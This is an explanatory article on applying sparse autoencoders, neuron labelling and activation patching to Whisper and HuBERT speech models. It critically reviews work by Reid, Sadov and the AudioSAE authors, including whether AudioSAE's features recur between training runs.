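# Sparse autoencoders and circuit methods applied to audio and speech models

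## What are these methods, and what does a speech model compute?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers record the numbers the network computes internally (its activations), look for patterns in them that match something a person can name, and change the activations to see whether the output changes. They developed most current methods on language models that take text, and since 2023 a much smaller body of work has applied the same methods to models that take sound. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) still describes sparse autoencoders, one of the main methods, as underexplored for audio.

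Much of this work is on Whisper, a family of speech recognisers that OpenAI released for anyone to download. Sadov's *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* reported over four million downloads of a single version in November 2024.

### How Whisper turns a recording into text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, which is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its first half, the encoder, turns sound into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), and its second half, the decoder, produces text from them.

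Whisper takes a 30-second segment of audio at 16,000 samples a second, which is 480,000 numbers. A fixed calculation first converts these into a log-mel spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. Each cell holds the logarithm of the energy in one frequency band at one moment. Whisper uses 80 bands, spaced on the mel scale, which roughly matches human hearing. It computes each column from a 25-millisecond window and moves the window 10 milliseconds for the next column, so 30 seconds give 3,000 columns.

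Two convolution layers come next. A convolution slides a small learned filter, here three columns wide, along the columns. The second layer moves in steps of two, which leaves 1,500 vectors. Each vector is one encoder position, or frame, and represents 20 milliseconds of sound.

A phone is a single speech sound as spoken, such as the "m" in "mug". A phone that lasts 80 milliseconds covers 80 / 20 = 4 encoder positions in Whisper. A text token is often a whole word, but in Whisper a sound much shorter than a word takes up several vectors, and the speaker's voice can extend over all 1,500. Other audio models divide time into different steps. Mimi, a codec that compresses speech into tokens, produces one token every 80 milliseconds, so the same phone might fill one token or straddle two. *Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) therefore labels each token with the phone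 that fills most of its window.

Positions are 20 milliseconds apart, but each one draws on a longer stretch of sound. Even before the first encoder layer, the vector at each position depends on 65 milliseconds of audio, because two stacked filters of three columns each span five columns of the spectrogram, and those columns come from 25-millisecond windows taken every 10 milliseconds. Within the encoder layers, every position can take in information from every other, so the vector at position 400, eight seconds into the recording, may hold information about the sound at three seconds. Listening to the sound at a vector's position therefore gives only a reasonable first guess at what the vector represents.

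Whisper tiny has 4 encoder layers and vectors of 384 numbers, small has 12 layers and 768 numbers, and large has 32 layers and 1,280 numbers. The decoder has the same number of layers and the same vector size. It generates the transcript one token at a time, computing each from the text so far and, through cross-attention, the encoder's 1,500 vectors. A few markers precede the words. One indicates either which of 99 languages is spoken or that there is no speech, and the next indicates the task, which is either transcription or translation into English.

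Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, including about 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English. The review *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains that "weak supervision" means that nobody guarantees the transcripts are accurate. Early versions of Whisper tended to add a plausible but almost always wrong name for the speaker, because many transcripts on the web include speakers' names. Radford and colleagues corrected this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without speakers' names.

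### HuBERT, which learns without transcripts

In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder-only model without transcripts in the main phase of training. Seven convolution layers shorten the raw waveform by a factor of 320, which at 16,000 samples a second again gives one vector every 20 milliseconds. To create prediction targets, they used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the frames of their training audio into 100 groups by acoustic similarity. Then they hid stretches of ten frames (200 milliseconds) and trained the encoder to predict the group of each hidden frame from the sound around it. For the second round, they clustered activations from the first model's sixth layer into 500 groups and trained the encoder to predict those instead.

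HuBERT BASE has 12 transformer layers and vectors of 768 numbers, the same as the encoder of Whisper small, which makes the two convenient to compare. They were trained very differently, Whisper to produce transcripts and HuBERT to predict missing sound, so their internals need not be similar. HuBERT BASE was trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks. Aparin and colleagues analysed this model but give the figure as 60,000 hours, which applies only to the larger HuBERT models.

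### The residual stream, neurons and superposition

At each position the encoder keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Layers add to this vector and do not replace it. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes layer $\ell$, with normalisation left out, as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

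Attention moves information between positions. The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer one, applies the same nonlinear function to every coordinate, and compresses the result back to the original width. A neuron is one coordinate of the longer vector. In Whisper, that vector is four times as wide as the residual stream, so each MLP in the tiny model has 4 × 384 = 1,536 neurons. Every layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can delete or swap any one of them.

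There is some reason to hope that each neuron means one thing, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the axes special. This reasoning doesn't apply to the coordinates of the residual stream. As Sadov explains for Whisper, rotating the whole stream, together with the matrices that connect the layers to it, would not change the model's behaviour.

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things, such as a vowel and a slamming door. One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. These directions overlap slightly, but the interference is limited as long as few of the properties occur at the same time. Under this hypothesis,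 each neuron contributes to many directions and so responds to a mix of properties.

Superposition remains a hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which developed it in very small networks, predicts that superposition also occurs in real models, but calls its findings on geometry and learning dynamics much more uncertain. Barez and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, since they can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each property its own. *AudioSAE* conflates the two, taking polysemanticity to mean that a model has learned more properties than a layer has dimensions. The method that the hypothesis inspired can find interpretable directions in audio models even if the hypothesis is wrong for them, so the method's success is not evidence for superposition.

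### Sparse autoencoders

That method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rebuilds each activation vector $x$ from a few entries of a long list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation encodes $x$, which has 768 numbers for Whisper small, as a list $f$ that is several times longer, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of that list to zero. The second equation decodes $f$ by multiplying each entry by a fixed direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adding up the results. An entry together with its direction is a feature, and the set of features is the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction loss $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Training uses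 no labels, so people name features afterwards, for example "m" or "laughter", by listening to the sounds on which they are active.

An invented example with two dimensions and three features shows the mechanics. Let A be an "m" with direction (0.8, 0.6), B a laugh with direction (−0.6, 0.8), and C an engine hum with direction (0, −1). The activation to rebuild is (1.8, 2.6). Let the encoder compute the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 3 for A, 1 for B and −2.6 for C, and let $\sigma$ turn negative values into zero. So $f$ = (3, 1, 0), and decoding gives

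$$3 \times (0.8,\ 0.6) + 1 \times (-0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.8,\ 2.6).$$

Two of the three features rebuild the activation exactly. Neither 1.8 nor 2.6 can be interpreted alone, because each mixes the "m" with the laugh, but the list of features separates the two sounds.

Suppose a sound has an "m" at strength 2 and a hum at strength 1, so that the activation is (1.6, 0.2). The dot products are 1.4, −0.8 and −0.2. The encoder misses the hum and gives the "m" a strength of 1.4 instead of 2, for a squared error of 0.64. Training can find better encoder weights than these, but with three features in two dimensions, no encoder of this form gets every pair right. In 768 dimensions, far more directions can be nearly perpendicular, so features tend to interfere with each other less.

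The choice of $\sigma$ and the loss has to keep the list sparse. Penalising the number of active entries directly gives training no usable gradient, so the original method uses an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda \sum_i |f_i|$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. This favours zeros but also shrinks the entries that should be large. For a single active feature with a direction of length 1, the loss is lowest when the feature's value is its true strength minus $\lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 1$ a feature with a true strength of 3 gets a value of 2.5. Researchers also have to fix the length of the decoder directions, because otherwise the SAE can lower the penalty by shrinking $f$ and lengthening the directions to match, without making $f$ any sparser.

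*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead used TopK for language models, which keeps the $k$ largest entries for each vector and sets the rest to zero. TopK has no penalty, so it causes no shrinkage. However, it gives every vector the same number of features, even when fewer would be enough.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes TopK's limit of $k$ features per vector by keeping the $n \times k$ largest entries across a batch of $n$ vectors. Suppose $k = 2$ and a batch has two vectors, one from the middle of a word with candidate entries 5, 4, 3 and 0.5, and one from a nearly silent position with 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first and 1 and 0.4 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of all eight, which are 5, 4, 3 and 1, so the word vector gets three features and the nearly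 silent one gets one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection so that a vector's features don't depend on what else is in the batch.

Bussmann and colleagues tested their method on two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It had lower reconstruction error than TopK at the same average sparsity, and the number of active features per vector ranged from one to more than 80. They did not test whether people find the resulting features easier to interpret, which low reconstruction error does not guarantee.

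### Which methods show cause

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's frozen activations, for example to distinguish "m" positions from all others. If it succeeds on new recordings, the property can be predicted from the activations. This is only a correlation, because the model may never use the information, and the probe can also succeed by detecting something else that tends to occur with the property. SAE features have the same limitation at first. A feature that is active on laughter correlates with laughter, but testing whether the model uses that feature requires changing it and observing the effect.

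Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure for text, and it applies directly to speech. A researcher saves the activations while the model transcribes "mug", then runs the model on a recording of "bug" and overwrites some of its activations with the saved ones. If the transcript moves towards "mug", those activations carry the difference between the two words and the model uses it. The swap makes sense only if the two recordings line up in time, and alignment is harder to arrange in speech than in text.

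The direction of the swap determines what the experiment shows. If swapping clean activations into a corrupted run restores the right answer, those activations were sufficient for it. If swapping corrupted activations into a clean run breaks the answer, the original activations were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, A and B. When the output needs both, corrupting A alone breaks it, but restoring A alone does not recover it. When either is enough, restoring A alone recovers the output, and corrupting A alone does not break it.

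Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or sometimes to its average. It also shows causal effect, but more crudely, since zeroing disturbs everything the component carried and can push the model into states that never arise in normal use. A null result is weak evidence that the component doesn't matter, because other components can compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components compensated for about 70% of what the ablation had removed.

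Steering adds a chosen direction $v$, scaled by $\alpha$, to the activations $h$ at run time ($\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$), or turns an SAE feature up or down before decoding. The direction can be the difference between average activations on two kinds of input, such as speech and noise. If the output shifts as predicted, the direction has causal influence, but the model may not ordinarily rely on it, or may also rely on other directions.

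A circuit is a set of components and connections that interventions have shown to carry out a specific computation. Circuit claims are the most demanding because they need evidence for the connections as well as the components. Ideally, removing the circuit stops the behaviour (necessity), and the behaviour persists when everything outside the circuit runs on corrupted activations (sufficiency). Barez and colleagues report that small circuits seldom meet both conditions, and that circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

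## What did the first neurons and dictionaries in Whisper respond to?

Ellena Reid made the first attempt to answer this question in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. She studied Whisper tiny, the smallest version, which has 39 million parameters, while at SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for people new to AI safety research.

Her reason concerned future multimodal models more than transcription. GPT-4 had begun to accept images as well as text, and she expected later models to take audio and video too. She argued that if researchers can't interpret the inputs to the parts of such a model that reason, they are unlikely to understand its reasoning, including any that is dangerous. Some models, such as Qwen2-Audio, now work this way. It passes the output of an unmodified Whisper large-v3 encoder to a language model with 7 billion parameters. *Beyond Transcription*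 (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) examined Qwen2-Audio alongside Whisper.

### Listening to a neuron

Researchers often work out what a neuron in a text model does by reading the passages that activate it most. Reid adapted this method to sound by running 10,000 two-second clips through Whisper and finding, for each neuron, the clips with the highest activation and the position of the peak in each. A listener can't recognise much from a single position, so she raised the volume around the peak, left the rest of the clip in place, and listened for what the loud moments had in common. The clips total about five and a half hours of audio and a million encoder positions, so the peaks come from the extreme end of each neuron's range.

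Reid published labels for the first 50 neurons of encoder block 2, the third of four blocks, counting from zero. She gave 37 a speech label, such as "m" for neuron 0, "w" for neuron 7 and "s" for neuron 40. Three others responded to noise, two to white noise and neuron 38 to a microphone. She marked the remaining ten as N/A, presumably because she heard nothing in common among the sounds that activated each one.

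The labels are everyday spellings, so "th" could mean the sound in "thin" or in "this". Of the 37 speech labels, 23 name a single sound. The other 14 name a group, such as "j/ch/sh" or "vowels", or a sequence, such as "st" or "the". Some labels also recur; three neurons are labelled "w" and three are labelled "I". The table therefore doesn't show one neuron per phone, even where the labels are right.

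The first 50 neurons are only about 3% of the 1,536 in the block, but they are about as good as a random sample because the order of neurons within a block has no meaning. Allowing only for sampling error, Reid could have labelled between roughly 67% and 89% of the neurons in this block. This estimate doesn't apply to the other blocks. In the comments under her post, Reid wrote that she found nothing "listenable" in blocks 0 and 1, and guessed that they respond to frequency patterns that people don't recognise as sounds. For block 3, the last one, the version of the post on her own website lists three neurons, which she labelled "f", "said" and "way/wait". The last two labels suggest whole words, but three hand-picked neurons aren't enough to show that the encoder progresses from phones to words.

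Reid's interpretability analysis of Whisper was early but small, with 50 labelled neurons in one block of the smallest model. Glazer and colleagues later called it the first large-scale interpretability analysis of Whisper, which overstates its size.

### Words in the decoder

Reid used the same clips to study neurons in the first block of the decoder, where she could read the transcripts of the top clips instead of listening. Neuron 10 was most active on food, with transcripts such as "cheese", "this salad" and "for lunch". Neuron 14 responded most to verbs for moving things, including "throw", "shaking" and "swept". Neuron 12 seemed to respond to numbers, especially ordinals such as "the 8th" and "the 20th". One of its ten clips had the transcript "Amen Perth", which contains no number but ends in "th", so this neuron may respond partly to those letters.

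Reid concluded that the decoder works with words from its first block onwards and has become a weak language model, although OpenAI trained it only on speech with transcripts. The neurons are little evidence that it models language, because a neuron that groups food words may only be responding to words already in the transcript, without helping to predict the next one.

Reid tested the claim more directly in another experiment. She gave the encoder only padding, with no sound, started the transcript with a word of her choice, and looked at the 20 tokens that the decoder rated most likely to come next. They were words that often follow the chosen word in ordinary text. Reid also compared the vectors that the decoder uses to represent tokens, and found "lug", "mug" and "tug" close to "rug". Tokens with similar vectors usually have related meanings in a text model, but in Whisper they can also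 be words that a listener might confuse.

### What a label by ear is worth

Someone who looks for a common element in a few clips will often find one. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, measured how often this happens with BERT, a language model for text. They collected the ten sentences with the highest activation for each of 25 coordinates of BERT's final vector and each of 33 random directions, then added 29 sets of ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether it held top sentences or random ones.

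Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the coordinates, the same as the share of neurons that Reid labelled. They also found one for 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the random sets. A high rate of labels therefore shows that the top examples have something in common, but not that the model uses that particular coordinate as a unit, since patterns were about as common for random directions.

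The patterns also changed with the data. Coordinate 221 appeared to detect song titles in Quora questions and dated historical events in Wikipedia passages. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across four datasets.

Reid used a single set of clips and reported no second listener, random clips or random directions. She acknowledged that using clips from a dataset may bias the labels towards what the dataset contains, and suggested instead building a sound that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. *Rough experiments in feature audiation* (2021) had already tried this on wav2vec 2.0, another speech encoder, and produced sounds that were only faintly speech-like in the early layers. Such sounds avoid the dataset's bias but are even harder to label by ear.

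In late 2024, Sadov partly checked Reid's results by repeating the work. He built an interface that marks the strongest activations on a spectrogram and plays the audio. Using recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings, he found that the first 50 neurons matched Reid's table, though he knew her labels when he listened, which makes agreement more likely. They disagreed about neuron 38. Reid heard a microphone, while Sadov suggested the start of an exclamation, with a question mark, in the notes to his code, *FREUD*. Both events involve a sudden onset, which may be what the neuron detects.

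The same notes contain the closest thing to a control in either study. Sadov looked at single coordinates of the residual stream after block 2 and found none that he could label. Two had unusual rhythms. Coordinate 85, for example, alternated between high and low values on a scale of 0.7 seconds. Listeners using this procedure evidently don't hear a phone in every direction they examine, which is some reason to think that Reid's neurons are better units than arbitrary directions. This evidence is weak, because Sadov gave no count and already expected this result because of Reid's post.

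An untrained network would be another useful control, since phones differ acoustically and some of that difference survives in any network that processes the sound. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) reports that, for a recurrent network trained on speech paired with images, a classifier working on short stretches of sound scored about as well before the network was trained as after. For a transformer trained for speech recognition, most of the tests showed a clear effect of training. Whisper is closer to the transformer, so its phone neurons are probably a product of training, but neither Reid nor Sadov compared it with an untrained copy.

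Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, studied MelHuBERT, a relative of HuBERT, without a listener. They relied on forced alignment, which uses a known transcript to mark when each phone starts and ends. For every frame of a given phone, they noted which neurons ranked in the top 1% by size of activation. A neuron unrelated to the phone should reach the top 1% on about 1% of the phone's frames, so they kept only neurons that did so more often.

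They also tested whether the neurons they found affect the model's performance, but only for speakers' gender, not for single phones. In a version of the model trained to identify speakers, they erased the contribution of the neurons specific to female voices, and the error rate rose by 18.58 points for women and 4.1 for men. Erasing the neurons for male voices raised it by 22.43 points for men and 2.24 for women. Reid's table is not supported by a chance level or a removal test, so her labels are best read as plausible descriptions of when the neurons are most active.

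### One sound or several?

Looking only at the highest activations can also miss other sounds a neuron responds to, so Reid listened to clips at several levels of activation. Neurons that had seemed to respond to one sound also responded to others at lower levels. Neuron 1 responded to "sh", "ch" and "j", and neuron 3 to "c" and "g". She concluded that these neurons are polysemantic.

Sadov heard much the same sounds in neuron 1, along with "tr", "dr" and "s", but he doubted that the neuron was polysemantic. All these sounds resemble "j". A neuron that detects only "j" would be very active on a clear "j" and somewhat active on similar sounds, so its activation level could represent confidence that the sound is "j". A similar explanation could apply to neuron 3 if "c" stands for the hard sound in "cat", because that sound and a hard "g" differ mainly in whether the vocal cords vibrate. The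 sounds in each of Reid's two examples are related, so neither neuron is clearly polysemantic.

However, Sadov also found two patterns that suggested the neurons don't encode sounds linearly. He reasoned that if a neuron encodes "m" linearly, a strong positive value should mean that an "m" is present and a strong negative value that it is absent. But neuron 0's strongest negative values also fell on "m". For neuron 1, he saw negative values between −0.17 and −0.15 just before and just after the strong positive ones. He took this "bookending" as stronger evidence against linear encoding.

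There may be a simpler explanation. Sadov recorded the neurons after GELU, the nonlinear function in Whisper's MLP blocks:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. GELU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. In between it dips, and Ultralytics, a software company, gives the lowest point as about −0.17, for an input of about −0.75. No neuron can go below that, however negative its input. The values that Sadov called strongly negative therefore come from inputs between roughly −1.1 and −0.5, which are only mildly negative.

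Suppose that the input to a "j" detector starts at −3, climbs to 3 as the "j" arrives, and falls back again. The documentation of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists GELU's output for these values, rounded here to three decimals:

| | Before | Onset | Rising | Peak | Falling | Offset | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Output | −0.004 | −0.159 | 0.841 | 2.996 | 0.841 | −0.159 | −0.004 |

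The input rises and falls with the evidence for "j", but the output has a negative value on each side of the peak, within the range Sadov reported. The same effect would put neuron 0's most negative values at the edges of an "m". It would also fit the isolated negative values Sadov saw for neuron 1, which mostly fell on "s", a sound close enough to "j" to raise the input partway. This explanation is an inference that could easily be tested by plotting the values before GELU. Until someone does, bookending is weak evidence against the confidence reading.

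### The first dictionaries

If neurons do mix sounds, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might separate them. Reid trained SAEs on the residual stream of Whisper tiny and reported that the features were highly interpretable and often matched phones. She named six features but did not report the size of the dictionaries, how accurately they reconstructed the activations, or what share of the features she could label. Sadov trained several more SAEs on two sizes of Whisper.

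| Dictionary | Model and block | Some features named by ear |
|---|---|---|
| Reid | tiny, block 2 | "an/in/on", "I", "l" |
| Reid | tiny, block 3 | "r", "n", "p" |
| Sadov, L1, 200 entries | tiny, block 2 | "m", "ch/sh", "i", "th", word boundaries |
| Sadov, TopK | tiny, block 2 | "w", "m", "r", "p/b", "a", microphone or mouth noise |
| Sadov, L1 | large-v3, block 16 | "t/d", "s", "you", "I", silence before speech |

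The word-boundary feature in Sadov's 200-entry dictionary is active between words even when the speaker leaves no silence there. Most of the entries he examined responded to several similar phones, which he attributed to the dictionary's size. The dictionary is unusually small, with fewer entries than the 384 numbers in the vector it reconstructs, so it was unlikely to separate sounds that the neurons mix.

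Sadov's TopK dictionary for the same block is far larger, with feature numbers running past 5,000. It has features for single phones, but also one for "p/b". Many of its features are dead, meaning they never activate, even though Sadov trained it with an optional loss term meant to prevent this.

Neither author compared how many features and how many neurons respond to just one sound, so their work doesn't show whether the features are easier to interpret than the neurons. Sadov searched by uploading a clip, noting which features were most active on it, and checking whether other recordings that activated them had the same sound. He found this more productive than browsing at random, and it is a sensible way to find good examples, but it can't show how typical they are, so it couldn't have settled the question.

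Sadov also found that L1 dictionaries tended to have lower reconstruction error, but TopK training was more stable. When he trained on everyday sounds to look for background noise in Whisper large-v1, every L1 run eventually collapsed into NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation), while the TopK runs converged. This is a useful practical warning but weak evidence about which method is better. Reconstruction error depends on how many features are active at once, and Sadov did not report matching the two methods on that. He also did not search systematically for good training settings, and the L1 dictionary for large-v3, which he trained on speech, did not collapse.

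Sadov went beyond listening in two demonstrations, where he manipulated features. In the first, he took the "th" feature from the 200-entry dictionary, set what his interface calls its ablation factor to −1, and had Whisper tiny transcribe an audiobook recording. The "th" disappeared from several places in the transcript. If the factor multiplies the feature's activation, as his other demonstration suggests, a factor of −1 reverses the feature's contribution and changes the residual stream twice as much as removing it would.

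The second demonstration used a feature in large-v3 that is active in the gaps between words where a reader would expect a comma. Sadov turned it up by a factor of 100 on the same recording, and the transcript filled with commas. *FREUD* describes neuron 1110 in Whisper tiny, which is active before the same kind of pause, so both the smallest and the largest Whisper models seem to detect these pauses.

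These demonstrations are better evidence than any of the labels, because Sadov changed a feature and the transcript changed as expected from its label. But he used one recording and did not report the effect of changing an unrelated feature by the same amount. A factor of 100 also pushes the activations far beyond their normal range. The result shows that this direction can make Whisper write commas, but not whether Whisper normally uses it to place them.

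## How is a sparse autoencoder trained on audio, and are its features stable?

Reid and Sadov trained their dictionaries informally and published few of the figures needed to judge them. Aparin and colleagues at Huawei gave a full training procedure in *AudioSAE*, presented at the language-processing conference EACL in March 2026. They also measured whether a second training run finds the same features as the first, and reported that over 50% recur. The name given to a feature that appears in only one run may describe a chance result of training more than the speech model.

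### From recordings to a dictionary

Aparin and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the output of every encoder layer. They analyzed Whisper small and HuBERT BASE, but also released dictionaries for HuBERT LARGE, Whisper large-v3 and a faster variant, large-v3-turbo, bringing the total to 112. They did not release the training code, so anyone repeating the runs must rewrite it from the paper's description.

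The reported 2,800 hours of training data is approximately the amount of audio the SAE processed, not the size of the collection. Each training step uses 2,500 activation vectors, or 50 seconds of sound, so 200,000 steps cover 10 million seconds, just under 2,800 hours. The 14 source datasets total about 55,800 hours, of which LibriHeavy, a speech dataset, accounts for 50,000. LibriHeavy had a low sampling weight, while small datasets of noise, sound events and emotional speech had high weights. The average batch was 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds.

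They also mixed noise into recordings with a probability of 5% and music with a probability of 2.5%, at signal-to-noise ratios between 0 and 20 decibels. At 0 decibels the added sound has as much power as the original, and at 20 decibels it has a hundredth as much.

Neighbouring frames of audio tend to be very similar, so a batch taken from one stretch of a recording would contain little variety. Aparin and colleagues therefore drew each batch at random from a buffer of 250,000 vectors, about 83 minutes of sound. They first scaled every vector to length 1, which makes errors comparable between layers.

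The SAE is a BatchTopK model with a dictionary of 6,144 features, eight times the length of the 768-dimensional activation vector. On average, *k* = 50 features are active per frame, or 0.8% of the dictionary. Aparin and colleagues found BatchTopK slightly better on both reconstruction and sparsity than TopK and JumpReLU, which zeroes every entry below a threshold learned separately for each feature.

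Aparin and colleagues train with a loss that contains only the reconstruction error, with no term to revive dead features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a dead feature receives no gradient, so training can't make it useful. A common remedy, used for speech-generation models in *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (2026), is an extra loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. Without this extra loss, Aparin and colleagues still had at least twice as many live features as the activation vector has numbers, but for a vector of 768 numbers that guarantees only 1,536 live features out of 6,144.

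### Reconstruction against sparsity

Allowing more active features per frame lowers the reconstruction error but makes each frame harder to interpret. In the invented example from the first section, two features, an "m" at strength 3 and a laugh at strength 1, rebuilt the activation (1.8, 2.6) exactly. If the SAE may keep only one feature, it keeps the "m", drops the laugh, and produces (2.4, 1.8). The squared error is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, which is 10% of the activation's squared length of 10.

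Aparin and colleagues trained SAEs with *k* set to 25, 50, 75, 100 and 200, and with dictionaries 8 and 32 times the size of the vector. Error fell as *k* rose, as expected. Dictionary size made little difference, though for HuBERT the smaller dictionary did slightly better when few features were active. The larger dictionary had more live features, but a smaller share of its features were live. They chose *k* = 50 and the smaller dictionary as a compromise. No measurement shows that 50 is the right number, and a different *k* would have given a somewhat different set of features.

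A reconstruction with low error can still lose information the model needs, so it helps to run the model on the reconstruction. When Aparin and colleagues replaced activations in Whisper small with the SAE's reconstructions, the word error rate on clean audiobook speech rose from 5.1% to 5.2%. The effect was larger on WHAM, a set of background-noise recordings, where the share of clips in which Whisper detected speech fell from 51% to 36% even though no features had been edited. They said this drop needs further study. Until it is explained, experiments that edit features should be compared with a run on the unedited reconstruction, because the SAE alone can change the result.

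### When two features count as the same

Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 12 in another. Aparin and colleagues match features by when they are active. If $A$ is the set of frames on which the first feature is active and $B$ the set for the second, their similarity is the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

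Suppose one feature is active on 100 frames, the other on 80, and both on 60. The union has 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 frames, so the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. Aparin and colleagues require an IoU above 0.5 for a match, so these features don't match. With 61 shared frames, the IoU would be 61/119 ≈ 0.51 and they would match. Coverage is the number of features in one dictionary that have at least one match in the other.

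This measure ignores a feature's direction and how strongly it is active, so it is useful for comparing different models, whose activation vectors have nothing in common, as long as both models divide time into the same frames. Ignoring these properties also makes the measure strict about how a dictionary divides up sounds. If one dictionary has a single feature for "m" and another splits those cases evenly between two features, the IoU is at most 0.5, and none of the three features has a match.

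Chance matches should be rare. Two unrelated features that are each active on a share $p$ of frames have an expected IoU of about $p/(2-p)$, which exceeds 0.5 only when $p$ is above two thirds. In the layers where Aparin and colleagues examined this, few features were active on more than half of frames, and most were active on less than a tenth.

### Do the features recur?

The test used 500 recordings each from LibriSpeech (audiobooks), FSD50K (sound events) and MTG-Jamendo (music). The table gives the number of features with a match, and that number as a percentage of the 6,144 features in the dictionary. In the rows marked "halfway", both dictionaries come from the same run, one saved after 100,000 steps and the other at the end.

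| Comparison | Test audio | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, two seeds | Speech | 419 (7%) | 1,768 (29%) | 2,930 (48%) | 4,295 (70%) | 3,164 (51%) |
| HuBERT, two seeds | Sound events | 447 (7%) | 1,395 (23%) | 2,292 (37%) | 2,725 (44%) | 1,826 (30%) |
| HuBERT, two seeds | Music | 363 (6%) | 1,517 (25%) | 2,537 (41%) | 3,390 (55%) | 2,267 (37%) |
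| HuBERT, halfway | Speech | 1,532 (25%) | 2,495 (41%) | 3,637 (59%) | 5,049 (82%) | 4,340 (71%) |
| Whisper, halfway | Speech | 1,277 (21%) | 1,987 (32%) | 1,610 (26%) | 3,746 (61%) | 4,650 (76%) |

The claim that over half of the features recur is true for three of the fifteen seed comparisons: layers 10 and 12 on speech, and layer 10 on music. At layer 1, only about one feature in fifteen recurs.

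These percentages understate how well the active features recur, because they divide by all 6,144 features. Dead features can't match anything, and a feature for guitars may never be active on an audiobook. In the halfway row, 1,532 features at layer 1 matched the earlier version of the same dictionary on speech, so at least that many were active. The 419 that recurred across seeds are therefore at most 27% of the active features, and the claim fails at layer 1 even when only active features are counted. At layers 4 and 7, the same calculation gives upper limits of 71% and 81%, so more than half of the active features may recur there.

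The abstract's "over 50%" has no direct support for Whisper, because Aparin and colleagues did not report a comparison across seeds for that model. They reported only how much the dictionary from halfway through training matched the final one. This is an easier test, because the two dictionaries share a starting point and half of their training. For HuBERT, the halfway figure was higher than the seed figure in all fifteen cases. If Whisper behaves similarly, a second seed would reproduce fewer than a third of the 6,144 features at layers 1, 4 and 7. At layers 10 and 12, the share could be above or below half.

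For comparison with text models, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched features by the similarity of their directions. Across two seeds, 42% of features recurred for the small language model Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, whose SAE had a much larger dictionary. Overlap was lower in the early layers and the last one, roughly as in HuBERT. It rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. The Pythia SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens, sixteen times the number of vectors in the AudioSAE recipe, so longer training might well make the audio features more stable.

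Comparing SAEs trained from two seeds gives an average rate of feature recurrence but can't identify which features are reliable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, which has the same vector width as HuBERT BASE. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were near that average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing the unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

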